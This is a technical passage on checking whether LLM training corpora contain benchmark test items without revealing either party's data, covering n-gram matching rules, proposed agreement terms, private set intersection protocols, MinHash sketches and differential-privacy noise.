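Besides containment, Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to score an item. Binary overlap is 1 if the item shares at least one n-gram with the corpus and 0 otherwise. Token overlap is the share of the item's tokens that lie inside at least one matching n-gram. The earlier toy pair about the train has a containment of 4/5 and a binary overlap of 1. If each word counts as a token, its token overlap is 6/7, because the matching n-grams cover every word except "nine".

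The choice matters most for lightly edited copies. The 60-word item with one changed word has a containment of 73% at n = 13, but its token overlap is 98% because the 59 unchanged words are all still part of a matching run. With a cut-off of 80%, only token overlap would catch the copy. But to calculate token overlap, the evaluator must learn which shingles matched, so PSI-CA is not enough.

The table gives some rules in use. Zhang and colleagues record the first four.

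| Model or study | Unit and length | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 characters | Any of three random substrings of the test item appears in a training example |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 tokens | Token overlap exceeds a threshold that Meta chose separately for each test set |
| Qwen2 (data removal) | 13 tokens | At least 13 tokens, and 60% of the shorter text, appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed |
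| Apple Intelligence | 4 to 13 tokens | Any shared run that is not in common usage |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8 tokens | A weighted score of 0.85 or more |
| Kim and colleagues | 13 words | Any shared run |

Several of these matching rules would be difficult to use in private. Meta picked the thresholds that showed the largest significant effect on its models' scores, so the parties could not fix them in advance. For Qwen2, Alibaba compared the order of tokens across whole texts. The K2 tool extends each match token by token, and the *MeditronFO* pipeline finds shared n-grams first and then aligns the two texts. Those steps need either both texts unencrypted or a protocol that takes much more computation than comparing hashes.

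Results from different matching rules are not comparable. *FLUX* (2026), a data-preparation pipeline, used decon to scan about 62 million documents and flagged 243, or four per million. The K2 Team used the same tool with its own settings and flagged 260 per million in its worst dataset. Kim and colleagues removed every document with a matching 13-word run from DCLM, a public web corpus, or about 1,300 per million. The corpora and test sets differed as well, but the loose 13-word rule probably explains some of the gap. When Kim and colleagues trained small models on the cleaned data, average accuracy on seven tests changed by about half a percentage point or less.

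### Questions, answers and passages

A test item may contain a passage, a question, several answer options and a correct answer. Kim and colleagues matched the passage, question and options together and left out the answer field. Users of Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public service that checks test sets, are instructed to submit the question for question-answering tests and the passage for language-understanding tests. The K2 Team splits each item into question, answer and passage, so that a document with only the question scores lower than one with the whole item.

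Matching the passage, question and answer separately is more informative than matching them as one text. A passage from Wikipedia will often be in the corpus even if the question is not, and a long passage can dominate the score for the whole item. But many answers are too short to match alone. An answer such as "42" has no 13-word shingle, and neither does a typical list of options. Joining the answer to the question creates shingles that span both, but these won't match if the web page lays the two out differently, for example with an extra "Answer:" in between.

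### What belongs to the training set

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining uses most of the corpus, mid-training continues on a smaller, more carefully chosen selection, and fine-tuning uses examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the results. Zhang and colleagues note that developers' public reports often don't make clear what the training set includes, and that internal records may not either.

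The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in mid-training and 330 billion in fine-tuning. Checking only the pretraining data would cover most of the text but could miss the worst leak. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement learning data of AI2's Olmo 3, an error AI2 has since fixed. In reinforcement learning, the correct answer may be stored in the scoring program, so the model never reads it but still learns from the score. The declared set should therefore include reference answers and test cases as well as the tasks.

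Synthetic data, meaning text generated by a model, is now a large part of some corpora. The K2 Team produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining and warns that such data can contain test items if it was built from benchmark problems. The generated text clearly belongs in the declared set. Whether the source documents also belong is less clear, because the new model was not trained on them. Checking them separately would catch test questions that appear in the sources but that the generator may have reworded so thoroughly that its output shares no shingles with the original.

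Data that the developer collected and then discarded should not count as training data, since including it would raise the measured overlap without affecting the model. In practice, it is easy to confuse the data available for training with the data used. The K2 Team's figures for its public datasets describe the text available to train its models, not the text used to train them. The team also scanned its data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. For two of its datasets, removal had not finished when it compiled its totals, leaving another 8,462 documents to delete. The parties should therefore name an exact version of the data, although this does not prove that the model was trained on that version.

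### The protocol that Zhang and colleagues proposed

Zhang and colleagues tried to settle many of these choices for the whole industry. Under their protocol, an outside party publishes the test sets and two programs. The developer runs the first program on its private training data to look up every test n-gram and calculate overlap scores for each item. The outside party uses the second program to combine these scores into figures for each test set, then publishes the figures. Only the first step takes much compute, so the outside party can try other ways of combining the scores without another pass over the corpus.

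The protocol uses 13-token n-grams and the test sets in HELM, a collection of evaluations from Stanford. It scores questions and reference answers separately. An item counts as a "possible" overlap if either part shares an n-gram with the corpus, and as a "likely" one if both parts have a token overlap of at least 0.8.

Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted the protocol. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives, since reporting high overlap casts doubt on a developer's own test results and rivals can avoid that embarrassment by reporting nothing. Privacy was less of an obstacle. Almost all the developers were willing to share scores for individual items if the evaluator did not learn which items they belonged to or what text had matched. The evaluator can calculate a percentage from these scores but cannot use them to remove the contaminated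 items.

The protocol hides the corpus but not the test set, so it does not work for secret tests. Its definitions would still be a sensible starting point for a private comparison.

### Terms two parties could sign

The terms below are for an evaluator with a secret test set. Two developers comparing corpora need only the rows on the program, text, shingles and training data.

| Subject | Term |
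|---|---|
| Program | Both parties run the same version of the same code. Before the real run, they process a public sample file and confirm that their hashes are identical. |
| Text | Convert to NFKC and lower case, remove punctuation but keep mathematical operators, and split at whitespace. For code and for languages without spaces, use 50-character shingles. |
| Shingles | Use runs of 13 words. Check shorter items in a second run with 8-word shingles, and report items that are too short even for that as unchecked. |
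| Common text | Delete shingles that occur in more than 1,000 documents of a named public corpus. The evaluator reviews the deletions from its test set first. |
| Item parts | Score the passage, the question and the answer options separately, using only the test split. |
| Threshold | Flag an item if the token overlap of its question is at least 0.8. If the protocol reveals only counts, use containment with a lower cut-off, fixed before the run. |
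| Training data | Include all text used in pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with synthetic data, reference answers and test cases. Leave out discarded data. |
| Source documents | Check the sources of synthetic data separately and report the result separately. |
| Gaps | The developer lists any training data it cannot supply, such as the pretraining data of another company's model that it built on. |
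| Version | The developer names the model and the exact version of each dataset. |

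## Computing the overlap without revealing the sets

Once two parties have agreed on their shingles and a seed, hashing the shingles and exchanging the lists would protect very little.

### Why plain hashes give the text away

A hash function is hard to reverse, but anyone who can guess the input can check the guess by hashing it. Suppose a developer sends an evaluator the hash of every 13-word shingle in its corpus. The evaluator can check whether the corpus contains a particular novel by hashing shingles from a few of its sentences and looking for the results in the list. Mixing a secret seed into the hashes does not prevent this, because both parties need the seed to produce matching hashes.

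A secret test set is even easier to attack. Neighbouring shingles share 12 of their 13 words, so a developer who knows one shingle of a question can recover the rest. To find the next word, the developer adds each word in a dictionary in turn to the last 12 words and checks which combination has a hash in the evaluator's list. With a dictionary of 100,000 words, recovering the other 47 words of a 60-word question takes fewer than five million hashes, which a laptop can compute in seconds. The developer could get the first shingle from an instruction that appears in many public tests, or from a sentence in Wikipedia.

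Published protocols have had similar flaws. *EsPRESSo* (Blundo, De Cristofaro and Gasti, 2011) points out one in an earlier method for comparing documents by their three-character shingles. One party had to give the other a list of every shingle in its collection, which let the other check whether a given word appeared there.

A MinHash sketch is much shorter than a full list of hashes, but it still lets an outsider with the seed test guesses about what the set contains. A guessed shingle is almost certainly in the set if one of its hashes equals the corresponding minimum, and certainly not in the set if one of its hashes is lower. For a test item of 60 shingles and a sketch of 100 hashes, this test settles about 81% of guesses. A 1,000-hash sketch of a whole corpus reveals far less about any one passage, since it represents at most 1,000 shingles out of perhaps a trillion.

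Riazi, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Sub-Linear Privacy-Preserving Near-Neighbor Search*, describe an attack that works even if the attacker doesn't have the seed. The attacker obtains sketches of several records it has chosen and measures how similar each is to the target's sketch. It can then work out the target's contents from these similarities, much as a surveyor locates a point from its distances to known landmarks.

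Riazi and colleagues combine c MinHash values into a single bit. For two documents with Jaccard index J, the bits agree with probability (Jᶜ + 1)/2. At J = 0.5 and c = 10 that is 50.05%, so the bits look unrelated. At J = 0.95 it is about 80%, so near-duplicates are still detectable. Two servers that do not collude compute the bits together, and neither learns the seed. They report that a typical PC can search three billion entries this way in real time. The method could help two developers find shared documents, but whoever holds the bits can see which documents are near-duplicates.

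### Counting shared elements with two secret exponents

Blundo and colleagues rely on a PSI-CA protocol that De Cristofaro and Gasti designed with Gene Tsudik. It uses the idea behind Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which is that raising a number to two secret powers gives the same result in either order:

(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

The parties do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Raising a number to a power is then easy, but working out the power from the result is infeasible with ordinary computers if the numbers are large enough.

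In the toy example below, an evaluator has three shingles and a developer has four. They work modulo 107. The evaluator's secret exponent is 3 and the developer's is 5. The hash values h are invented, and the other columns follow from them.

| Shingle | Evaluator has it | Developer has it | h | h³ | h¹⁵ | h⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the train leaves | yes | yes | 10 | 37 | 39 | 62 |
| leaves the station | yes | yes | 12 | 16 | 83 | 57 |
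| station at nine | yes | no | 9 | 87 | 49 | 92 |
| every day the | no | yes | 14 | | | 42 |
| station at noon | no | yes | 13 | | | 3 |

1. The evaluator cubes its three hashes and sends the results: 37, 16 and 87.
2. The developer raises each of these to the fifth power, which gives 39, 83 and 49. It shuffles them and returns 49, 39 and 83.
3. The developer raises its own four hashes to the fifth power, shuffles them and sends 42, 62, 3 and 57. In the real protocol, it sends a short hash of each number instead of the number itself.
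4. The evaluator removes its own exponent from the three numbers it got back. Modulo 107, raising a number to the 71st power undoes cubing, so 49, 39 and 83 become 92, 62 and 57. Two of these, 62 and 57, are in the developer's list, so the sets share two shingles.

The developer sees only 37, 16 and 87. It might guess that the evaluator has "station at nine" and calculate that shingle's hash, 9, but without the evaluator's exponent it cannot tell whether 9 became 87. The evaluator likewise cannot test guesses about the developer's unmatched numbers, 42 and 3. It knows that two of its own three shingles matched, but the developer's shuffling hides which two. Either party could try every exponent in this toy example, but a real exponent is at least 160 bits long, which makes that infeasible.

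Each party also learns the size of the other's set. Only the evaluator learns the count, so the developer has to rely on the evaluator to report it.

If the developer returned the evaluator's numbers in their original order, the evaluator would see exactly which shingles matched, and the protocol would become ordinary PSI. The developer could instead shuffle only within each test item. The evaluator would then learn roughly how many shingles of each item matched, which is what it needs to drop contaminated questions. But the developer would learn how many shingles each item has, and the original protocol's security proof does not cover this version.

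### Running the protocol on MinHash sketches

To estimate the Jaccard index privately, each party computes a MinHash sketch on its own machines and enters it into PSI-CA in place of the full set. Each party first pairs every minimum in the sketch with its position number. The third entry, for example, becomes (shingle, 3), where the shingle is the one with the smallest value under the third hash function. Without the numbers, a shingle that was smallest under function 3 for one party and function 7 for the other would count as a match. Dividing the number of shared pairs by k gives the usual estimate of J.

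Blundo and colleagues timed both versions on two PCs with a simulated 9 Mbps connection. Each party had a set of 1,000 elements.

| | Exact Jaccard index | MinHash with k = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Elements each party enters | 1,000 | 400 |
| Running time | 0.23 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Running time without privacy | 0.018 seconds | 0.007 seconds |
| Data exchanged | 276 KB | about 110 KB |

The last figure is calculated from the number of bits the protocol sends per element. Blundo and colleagues put the error at about 5%, using the rule of thumb 1/√k, but the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. The saving is modest here because the sets are small. For a corpus, k stays the same however many shingles there are, and the only heavy computation is ordinary hashing that the developer does alone.

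These tests used 1,024-bit numbers, which are no longer secure enough. Current versions use 256-bit points on an elliptic curve, which are much harder to attack.

The sketches also hide the sizes of the sets. PSI-CA reveals how many elements each party enters, but with MinHash that number is always k. Developers who convert J into containment lose this protection, because the conversion requires both set sizes.

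Comparing individual documents takes much longer. Blundo and colleagues tested 393 scientific papers averaging 1,307 distinct three-character shingles each, and found an average error of 9% with 100 hashes and 14% with 40. They estimated that comparing one document with 100,000 others would take 17.4 hours with the exact method, or 32 minutes with 40 hashes. At the faster rate, two developers with a billion documents each would need about 600 million years to compare every pair.

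### How much data the parties exchange

Liang and colleagues use a slightly different version of PSI-CA. The developer sends back the evaluator's doubly blinded elements as 80-bit hashes and its own elements as full 256-bit points, and the evaluator then applies its exponent to the developer's points. If the evaluator has v elements and the developer has w, the traffic in bits is

256(v + w) + 80v

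For sets of equal size, this comes to 592 bits per element, so two sketches of 500 hashes each need 296,000 bits, or 37 kilobytes. Liang and colleagues also include dummy entries to add noise to the count, which raises the total slightly.

For a test set of 10⁶ shingles and a corpus of 10¹², the formula gives 2.56 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 32 terabytes. The developer's points account for nearly all of this. Liang and colleagues' printed formula has 80w in place of 80v, which makes no difference when the sets are equal in size but would give 42 terabytes here. The printed version does not match the messages in their protocol when the evaluator goes first.

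The order of messages in the toy example requires much less communication when the sets differ greatly in size, because the developer sends its own elements only as short hashes. The table compares the two message orders, using 256-bit points and 80-bit hashes for both.

| Comparison | Elements entered | Liang and colleagues' order | Order in the toy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two corpora, MinHash | 500 and 500 | 37 KB | 37 KB |
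| Two corpora, MinHash | 18,400 and 18,400 | 1.4 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Test set and corpus, 1% FracMinHash | 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ | 320 GB | 100 GB |
| Test set and corpus, exact | 10⁶ and 10¹² | 32 TB | 10 TB |
| Two corpora, exact | 10¹² and 10¹² | 74 TB | 74 TB |

False matches are not a concern at 80 bits, because the exact check of a test set involves 10¹⁸ possible pairs and the expected number of accidental matches among them is less than one millionth.

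Ten terabytes take about 22 hours to send at 1 Gbps, and 32 terabytes take about three days. The evaluator does not need to store the data, because it can keep its own million hashes in memory and check the developer's as they arrive. The toy example's order also leaves the evaluator with much less computation, since it processes only its own million elements. With Liang and colleagues' order, it would have to apply its exponent to all 10¹² of the developer's points.

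The developer has to raise 10¹² hashes to its secret power in either case. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2026) say in *Faster Than Ever* that modern Diffie-Hellman protocols can intersect sets of about a million elements in tens of seconds. At 30 seconds per million, a trillion elements would take about a year on one machine, or eight hours on a thousand. A large AI developer could do that. As Blundo and colleagues note, the party with the large set can also do this work once and reuse it with any number of partners, although an evaluator could then learn more by combining the results of several runs.

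### Faster protocols built on oblivious transfer

Diffie-Hellman protocols are slow because they perform a computationally intensive public-key operation for every element. Newer PSI protocols use only a few such operations and do the rest with fast hashing.

The protocol of Ling and colleagues starts with at most 128 oblivious transfers. In each one, the receiver ends up with two random keys, a and b, and the sender gets one of them. The receiver does not learn which one, and the sender does not learn the other. The parties then use each pair of keys to produce one bit for each element:

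1. For each of its elements y, the receiver hashes y with a and with b, keeps one bit of each result and combines them by XOR, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. It packs these combined bits into a compact table and sends it. The table returns the right bit for any element in the receiver's set and a random-looking one for anything else.
2. For each of its elements x, the sender hashes x with the one key it has. If that key is a, it keeps the resulting bit. If the key is b, it combines the bit by XOR with the table's entry for x. When x is in the receiver's set, this cancels the b part and leaves the bit that a would have given.
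3. The sender strings together the bits from all the key pairs, hashes the result and sends it. The receiver, which knows every a, computes the same values for its own elements and looks for matches.

Elements that the receiver lacks produce random-looking strings. The table is also unreadable to the sender, who is always missing one of the two keys.

Ling and colleagues ran their protocol and two older types of protocol on a laptop. The first expands a few oblivious transfers into many, one for every table position. The second uses vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), which gives the parties long lists of random numbers linked by a secret equation. Each party had 2²⁰ (about a million) or 2²⁴ (about 17 million) elements.

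| Protocol | Time for 2²⁰, local network | Time for 2²⁴, local network | Time for 2²⁴ at 100 Mbps | Data exchanged for 2²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older oblivious transfer | 2.6 s | 48 s | 197 s | 1,893 MB |
| VOLE | 1.03 s | 22.1 s | 66.5 s | 491 MB |
| Ling and colleagues, semi-honest | 0.74 s | 14.4 s | 56.1 s | 491 MB |
| Ling and colleagues, malicious | 0.76 s | 14.6 s | 62.8 s | 571 MB |

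Timings from different papers are hard to compare. *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (2022) reports 0.37 seconds for 2²⁰ elements, or 0.16 seconds with four threads, which is faster than anything in the table. The hardware probably explains much of the difference.

All of these protocols reveal which elements match. To produce only a count, Ling and colleagues add a second stage in which the parties compare masked values inside a small secure computation. On a local network, their version was about 12 times as fast as the best earlier PSI-CA protocol they tested. But it sends more data than that protocol and was slower at 10 Mbps. The choice hardly matters for sketches of a few hundred hashes, because the Diffie-Hellman version takes a fraction of a second.

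The faster protocols would help most with finding shared documents. With banding, each developer could number the 20 bands of each document's sketch, hash them and enter the hashes into PSI. A billion documents would produce 20 billion elements. If Ling and colleagues' figures scale in proportion, the run would take about five hours and exchange roughly 585 gigabytes. The receiver would learn which of its documents resemble something in the other corpus, which both developers would have to accept.

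### Protocols for sets of very different sizes

In all the protocols above, the traffic grows with the larger set. Some PSI protocols avoid this by using homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The party with the small set encrypts its elements and sends them to the other party, which compares them with the large set on its own machines and returns only a short encrypted answer.

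Security Boulevard's *Recurrent Private Set Intersection for Unbalanced Databases with Cuckoo Hashing* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind for parties that compare their sets repeatedly. A run took 20 milliseconds on a 10 Gbps network and 240 milliseconds at 100 Mbps, but the summary omits the set sizes, so these times are little help in estimating how long a run on a training corpus would take. *Finding Balance in Unbalanced PSI* instead builds on private information retrieval, which lets a client fetch a record from a server without revealing which one.

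The drawback is the amount of computation. In general, the developer has to process its whole set, because skipping part of it would show that the evaluator's elements were not there. Ling and colleagues found that their ordinary PSI protocol was up to a hundred times as fast as two specialised protocols on a local network. At 10 Mbps, it was still the fastest when the sender's set was less than about 64 times the size of the receiver's. A corpus may be a million times the size of a test set, so a specialised protocol could be worthwhile on a slow connection, but two organisations that can move 10 terabytes in a day have less need for one.

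### MinHash under homomorphic encryption

In *MatcHEd*, Shokri, Gouert and Tsoutsos run all of MinHash, including the hashing, on encrypted data. A user encrypts two or more sets and uploads them to a cloud server, which computes and compares the sketches without seeing the sets' contents. The user then decrypts the result. Shokri and colleagues tested the method by looking for plagiarism in encrypted documents.

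Shokri and colleagues' scheme encrypts every bit separately and builds each calculation out of logic gates. Each gate takes up to 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The usual hash function for MinHash, (ax + b) mod p, needs a great many gates because it divides by p, so they replace it with one made from simple bit operations. They also have to fix the size of each set before building the circuit.

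Even with a hash function that needs fewer gates, sketching a test item this way is slow, and sketching a training corpus would take far too long. If hashing one shingle and comparing the result with the current minimum took just 100 gates, a 100-hash sketch of a 60-shingle test item would need 600,000 gates, or up to 100 minutes without parallel processing.

MatcHEd is designed for a single owner who wants to use someone else's computers and who holds the only decryption key. Two developers can each compute a sketch of their own text without encryption, so only the comparison has to be private. Blundo and colleagues calculated that an earlier method for the comparison, which used a simpler kind of homomorphic encryption, took 38 times as much computation as PSI-CA and nearly twice the traffic.

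### Removing duplicates across many parties

The published system closest to a private comparison of training corpora is EP-MPD, the federated-learning protocol in *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)*.

Two parties can remove duplicates simply by running PSI and having one of them delete the shared items. With more than two, standard multi-party PSI finds only the items that every party has, so it misses a document shared by only three of 50 parties. EP-MPD therefore checks every pair of parties. To save time, it divides the parties into groups and compares each party in one group with all those in another.

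In a test with 50 parties, each had 2¹⁹ items (about 524,000), 30% of them duplicates. The version based on fast symmetric encryption took 1,160 seconds, and the one based on public-key operations took 7,653. Each party's own work took less time in the public-key version, at 111 seconds compared with 641. In separate tests with ten parties, removing duplicates cut training time by up to 28% and improved the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, by up to 20%.

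EP-MPD would need changes to suit rival developers. Each party learns which of its items others also have, but developers may want to disclose only a total. The protocol also relies on a third party, such as a secure enclave, that must not collude with anyone and may learn how many items match. It finds only exact duplicates, so catching near-duplicates would require banding or fuzzy PSI, which also matches elements that are close but not identical.

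### What the security proofs cover

Most of these protocols come with a proof by simulation, which shows that a party could have produced everything it sees during the protocol from its own input and the result alone. The party therefore learns nothing more from the messages.

Liang and colleagues outline such a proof for PSI-CA. Suppose the evaluator has three elements and learns that two match. A simulator given only this count and the size of the developer's set can pick two of the evaluator's elements at random, create matching entries for them and fill the rest of the developer's list with random points. The evaluator cannot distinguish this list from a real one if the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption holds. This assumption says roughly that a number raised to an unknown power looks random, even to someone who has seen other numbers raised to the same power.

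The proof applies only to semi-honest parties. A developer who departed from the protocol could return random numbers in place of the evaluator's doubly blinded elements. None would match, so the evaluator would get a count of zero and could not tell that the developer had cheated. Shokri and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a malicious cloud server could return a wrong answer, although it could not read the data.

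Ling and colleagues prove one version of their PSI protocol secure against malicious parties. For sets of 2²⁰ elements, it exchanges 36 megabytes instead of 30 and takes almost the same time. The extra protection is partly against a receiver that packs more elements into its table than it declared, which would let it test more guesses about the sender's set. But the count-only version is secure only against semi-honest parties, because it relies on a way of arranging elements in a table that is hard to protect against cheating. Ling and colleagues say the only known protocol of this general type with malicious security is nearly 20 times slower than a semi-honest equivalent.

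Neither a semi-honest nor a malicious security proof shows that a party entered its real set. Blundo and colleagues assume that a semi-honest party does not misrepresent the size or content of its set, and malicious security guarantees only that the result is correct for whatever set a party entered.

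## What the result itself reveals

A protocol that reveals only the overlap can still expose individual documents, because a party can choose what to compare. Suppose an evaluator runs PSI-CA on a test set of a million shingles and learns that the developer's corpus contains 41,200 of them. It then adds a 60-word passage from a novel, which has 48 shingles of 13 words, and runs the protocol again. The count rises to 41,248 if the corpus contains the whole passage and stays at 41,200 if it contains none of its shingles. The evaluator could also learn this in one run by entering only the passage.

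A party can infer private information from the output even when both parties follow every step correctly, so a security proof does not rule this out. *Learning from Functionality Outputs*, by Falzon and Tang, points out that security models usually leave out such inferences. If the developer learns the count, it can also exploit this by entering a "corpus" made of one guessed question to find out whether that question is on the test.

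With small sets, even one honest comparison can reveal elements. *PrivMin* (2017) gives the example of two readers with five interests each and a Jaccard index of 0.429, or 3/7, which means they share three interests. If one reader's interests are history, science, travel, cookbooks and fiction, and she knows the other reader dislikes the last two, she can infer that they share the first three.

MinHash is much less likely to leak information, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks. Adding 48 shingles to a set of a million changes a 500-hash sketch only about 2.4% of the time, and comparing a single passage with a whole corpus would almost never produce a match.

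### Secret and public hash functions

Differential privacy is the usual form of guarantee. It requires that adding or removing one element x barely changes the probability of any result. For every set S of possible results,

P[result in S, with x] ≤ e^ε · P[result in S, without x] + δ

and the same must hold with the two cases swapped. At ε = 1, the result can change someone's odds that x is in the set by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from rare failures governed by δ.

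Liang and colleagues prove that a MinHash count is differentially private without added noise, with a negligible δ, if nobody knows the hash functions, the intersection is a constant fraction of both sets, and the sets are much larger than the sketch. The count varies randomly with the choice of hash functions, with a standard deviation of about 11 for 500 hashes at J = 0.5. Adding one shingle to a set of a million usually leaves the count unchanged and almost never moves it by more than three, so the random variation hides the change.

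The theorem depends on the condition on the intersection. If two sets share nothing, the count is always zero, so a single match would prove that someone had added a shared element. The theorem therefore suits two corpora of similar size but not a test set and a corpus, because their intersection is a tiny fraction of the corpus even if every test item has leaked.

Keeping the hash functions secret would require hashing every shingle under encryption, which is far too slow for a corpus, so in practice both parties know the seed. The same two sets then always give the same count. An attacker who knows both sets, except for whether the other party has a shingle x, can compute the count with x and without it. If the two counts differ, the real count reveals whether the other party has x, so the result is not differentially private.

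For most shingles the two counts are equal and the attacker learns nothing. In a corpus of 10¹² shingles, the chance that a given one supplies any of 500 minima is about one in two billion. But the few shingles that do supply a minimum have no protection. A party that chose the seed alone could make its target one of them by trying seeds until one gave the target a low enough hash value, which would take about a trillion hash calculations. Both parties should therefore contribute to the seed.

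### Is web text hard enough to guess?

Few attackers know all but one shingle of someone else's corpus. Liang and colleagues therefore also consider distributional differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that assumes the attacker is uncertain about the rest of the other set, even if it knows its own set and exactly which elements the two share.

That uncertainty can replace added noise. Suppose a shared shingle supplies the attacker's minimum at some position. The two minima match unless one of the other party's unseen shingles has a lower hash value. An attacker who cannot guess those shingles cannot compute their hashes, so the outcome is effectively random to the attacker. Over many such positions, the total number of matches becomes unpredictable. In calculations for sets of a million elements, Liang and colleagues found that ε was roughly between 0.5 and 5 with at least 500 hashes.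 More hashes gave better privacy because they added more random outcomes to the count.

The proof requires every unseen element to be very hard to guess, even for someone who knows all the others. Shingled text fails this requirement because, as in the attack on plain hashes, anyone who knows one shingle needs to guess only one word to get the next. With 100,000 possible words, that is at most 17 bits of uncertainty, whereas cryptographers typically want 128. The other party can also download the web pages that make up much of a training corpus, and the author of a published novel already knows its text.

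A second theorem requires only that the unseen set as a whole be hard to guess. It assumes that the set is n elements drawn at random from about n⁴ possibilities, and it holds even if the attacker knows up to roughly a ninth of the information in the set. For 10¹² shingles, the theorem therefore requires about 108 bits of uncertainty per shingle, but overlapping shingles could provide at most 17, even if every word in the corpus were random. So neither theorem covers a shingled corpus, however private the text is.

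The developer would have no proof that the count keeps its corpus private, but that does not mean a practical attack exists. A count between 0 and 500 carries only about nine bits of information, and an attacker would need to know nearly all of the other corpus to learn much about a single passage in it.

An earlier version of *On the Privacy of Sublinear-Communication Jaccard Index Estimation via Min-hash Sketching*, by Choi, Dachman-Soled and colleagues, ruled out added noise, partly to make results reproducible. That would help an auditor who wanted to rerun a comparison and get the same number. Deriving the noise from the data would also make results repeatable, but Choi and colleagues warn that it can open a system to attack. The published version recommends fresh noise and treats the noiseless results mainly as reassurance about counts that people have already released.

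### Adding noise to the count

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is how far one element can move the count. In principle a new shingle could take the minimum at all 500 positions, but this is fantastically unlikely. Liang and colleagues therefore use the smallest number s for which the chance of taking s or more minima is at most δ/2. For a set of n elements, that chance is no greater than

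C(k, s) · (1/(n + 1))ˢ

where C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose s positions out of k. Take k = 500, n = 10⁶ and δ = 2⁻⁴⁰, so that δ/2 is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. For s = 3 the bound is 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too high. For s = 4 it is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the sensitivity is 4. (This is slightly cautious. If a shingle takes fewer than four minima, it can move the count by at most three.)

Each party then draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero and has a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7 matches, which adds an error of 0.011 to the estimate of J. The sampling error at J = 0.3 is 0.020. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is 0.023, about 14% more than without noise.

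The parties add the noise by putting dummy elements in their sketches. In this example, they cap the noise at 114 in either direction because larger values have a probability below δ/2. Each party adds 228 dummies. Suppose the true count is 150.

1. The developer draws its noise, say +5, and makes 114 + 5 = 119 of its dummies match the evaluator's.
2. PSI-CA gives the evaluator a count of 150 + 119 = 269. The evaluator subtracts 114 and gets 155.
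3. The evaluator draws its own noise, say −2, and sends the developer 153. The developer subtracts its 5 and gets 148.

Each party gets the true count plus noise that only the other party knows. The dummies raise the traffic from 37 to 54 kilobytes. They would also let a dishonest developer move the estimate of J by up to 0.23 in either direction.

### From one shingle to a whole novel

Hiding one shingle helps little if the other party can ask about a whole passage or book, but the same formula works for these larger units. A document that supplies m of the n shingles in a corpus has an m/n chance of supplying the minimum at any given position. The table applies this to a corpus of 10¹² shingles, again with k = 500, ε = 1 and δ = 2⁻⁴⁰.

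| Material to hide | Shingles | Sensitivity | Error that the noise adds to J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shingle | 1 | 2 | 0.006 |
| A 60-word passage | 48 | 2 | 0.006 |
| A novel | 100,000 | 3 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 novels | 10⁹ | 12 | 0.034 |
| A source that makes up 5% of the corpus | 5 × 10¹⁰ | about 67 | 0.19 |

Two developers can therefore protect every novel in their corpora with noise well below the sampling error.

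An exact check of a test set is harder to protect, because a passage can change the count by 48 shingles and a novel can change it by 100,000. For a test set of a million shingles, noise that hides the passage adds an error of only 0.007 percentage points to the containment, while noise that hides the novel adds 14 percentage points.

Results for individual items are even harder to protect. The developer could use randomised response, a survey technique in which people give the true answer with a fixed probability and the opposite answer otherwise. For a yes-or-no answer at ε = 1, the probability of a true answer is e/(1 + e), or 73%. If 1,000 of 10,000 test items were in the corpus, the evaluator would get a "yes" for about 730 of them and for about 2,400 of the 9,000 clean items. If the evaluator discarded every item marked "yes", most of the discarded items would be clean.

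### Publishing a noisy sketch

Each party could instead add noise to its own sketch and publish it, so that anyone could compare two sketches without a protocol. Aumüller and colleagues tested two methods. One shortens the minima, as in b-bit MinHash, and applies randomised response. The other adds Laplace noise to each value. The table gives each method's average error at J = 0.5, ε = 4 and δ = 0.0001.

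| Elements in each set | Randomised response | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An error of 0.35 makes the estimate almost worthless. These figures are for hiding one element, and the error depends on what fraction of the set is hidden. Hiding a 48-shingle passage in a 2,000-shingle document is about as hard as hiding one element in a set of 42, so noisy sketches would be a poor way for two developers to find shared documents.

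Aumüller and colleagues also searched a film-rating dataset for users with similar tastes, limited to those who had rated at least 500 films highly. Without noise, one-bit sketches put a user's true nearest neighbour in the top ten 58% of the time. With randomised response, that share fell to 31% at ε = 8 and 19% at ε = 4.

*PrivMin* adds noise while making the sketch. At some positions it picks a hash value at random, favouring low ones, instead of always taking the minimum. It assumes a trusted cloud platform that holds both sets, which rival developers are unlikely to accept. Liang and colleagues consider PrivMin sound but very noisy. Aumüller and colleagues found that a later scheme of this kind, from 2019, was not differentially private. The later scheme picked only from the hash values of elements in the user's set, so a value in the sketch proved that the user had the corresponding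 element. With its published settings, it added no noise once ε reached 1.2.

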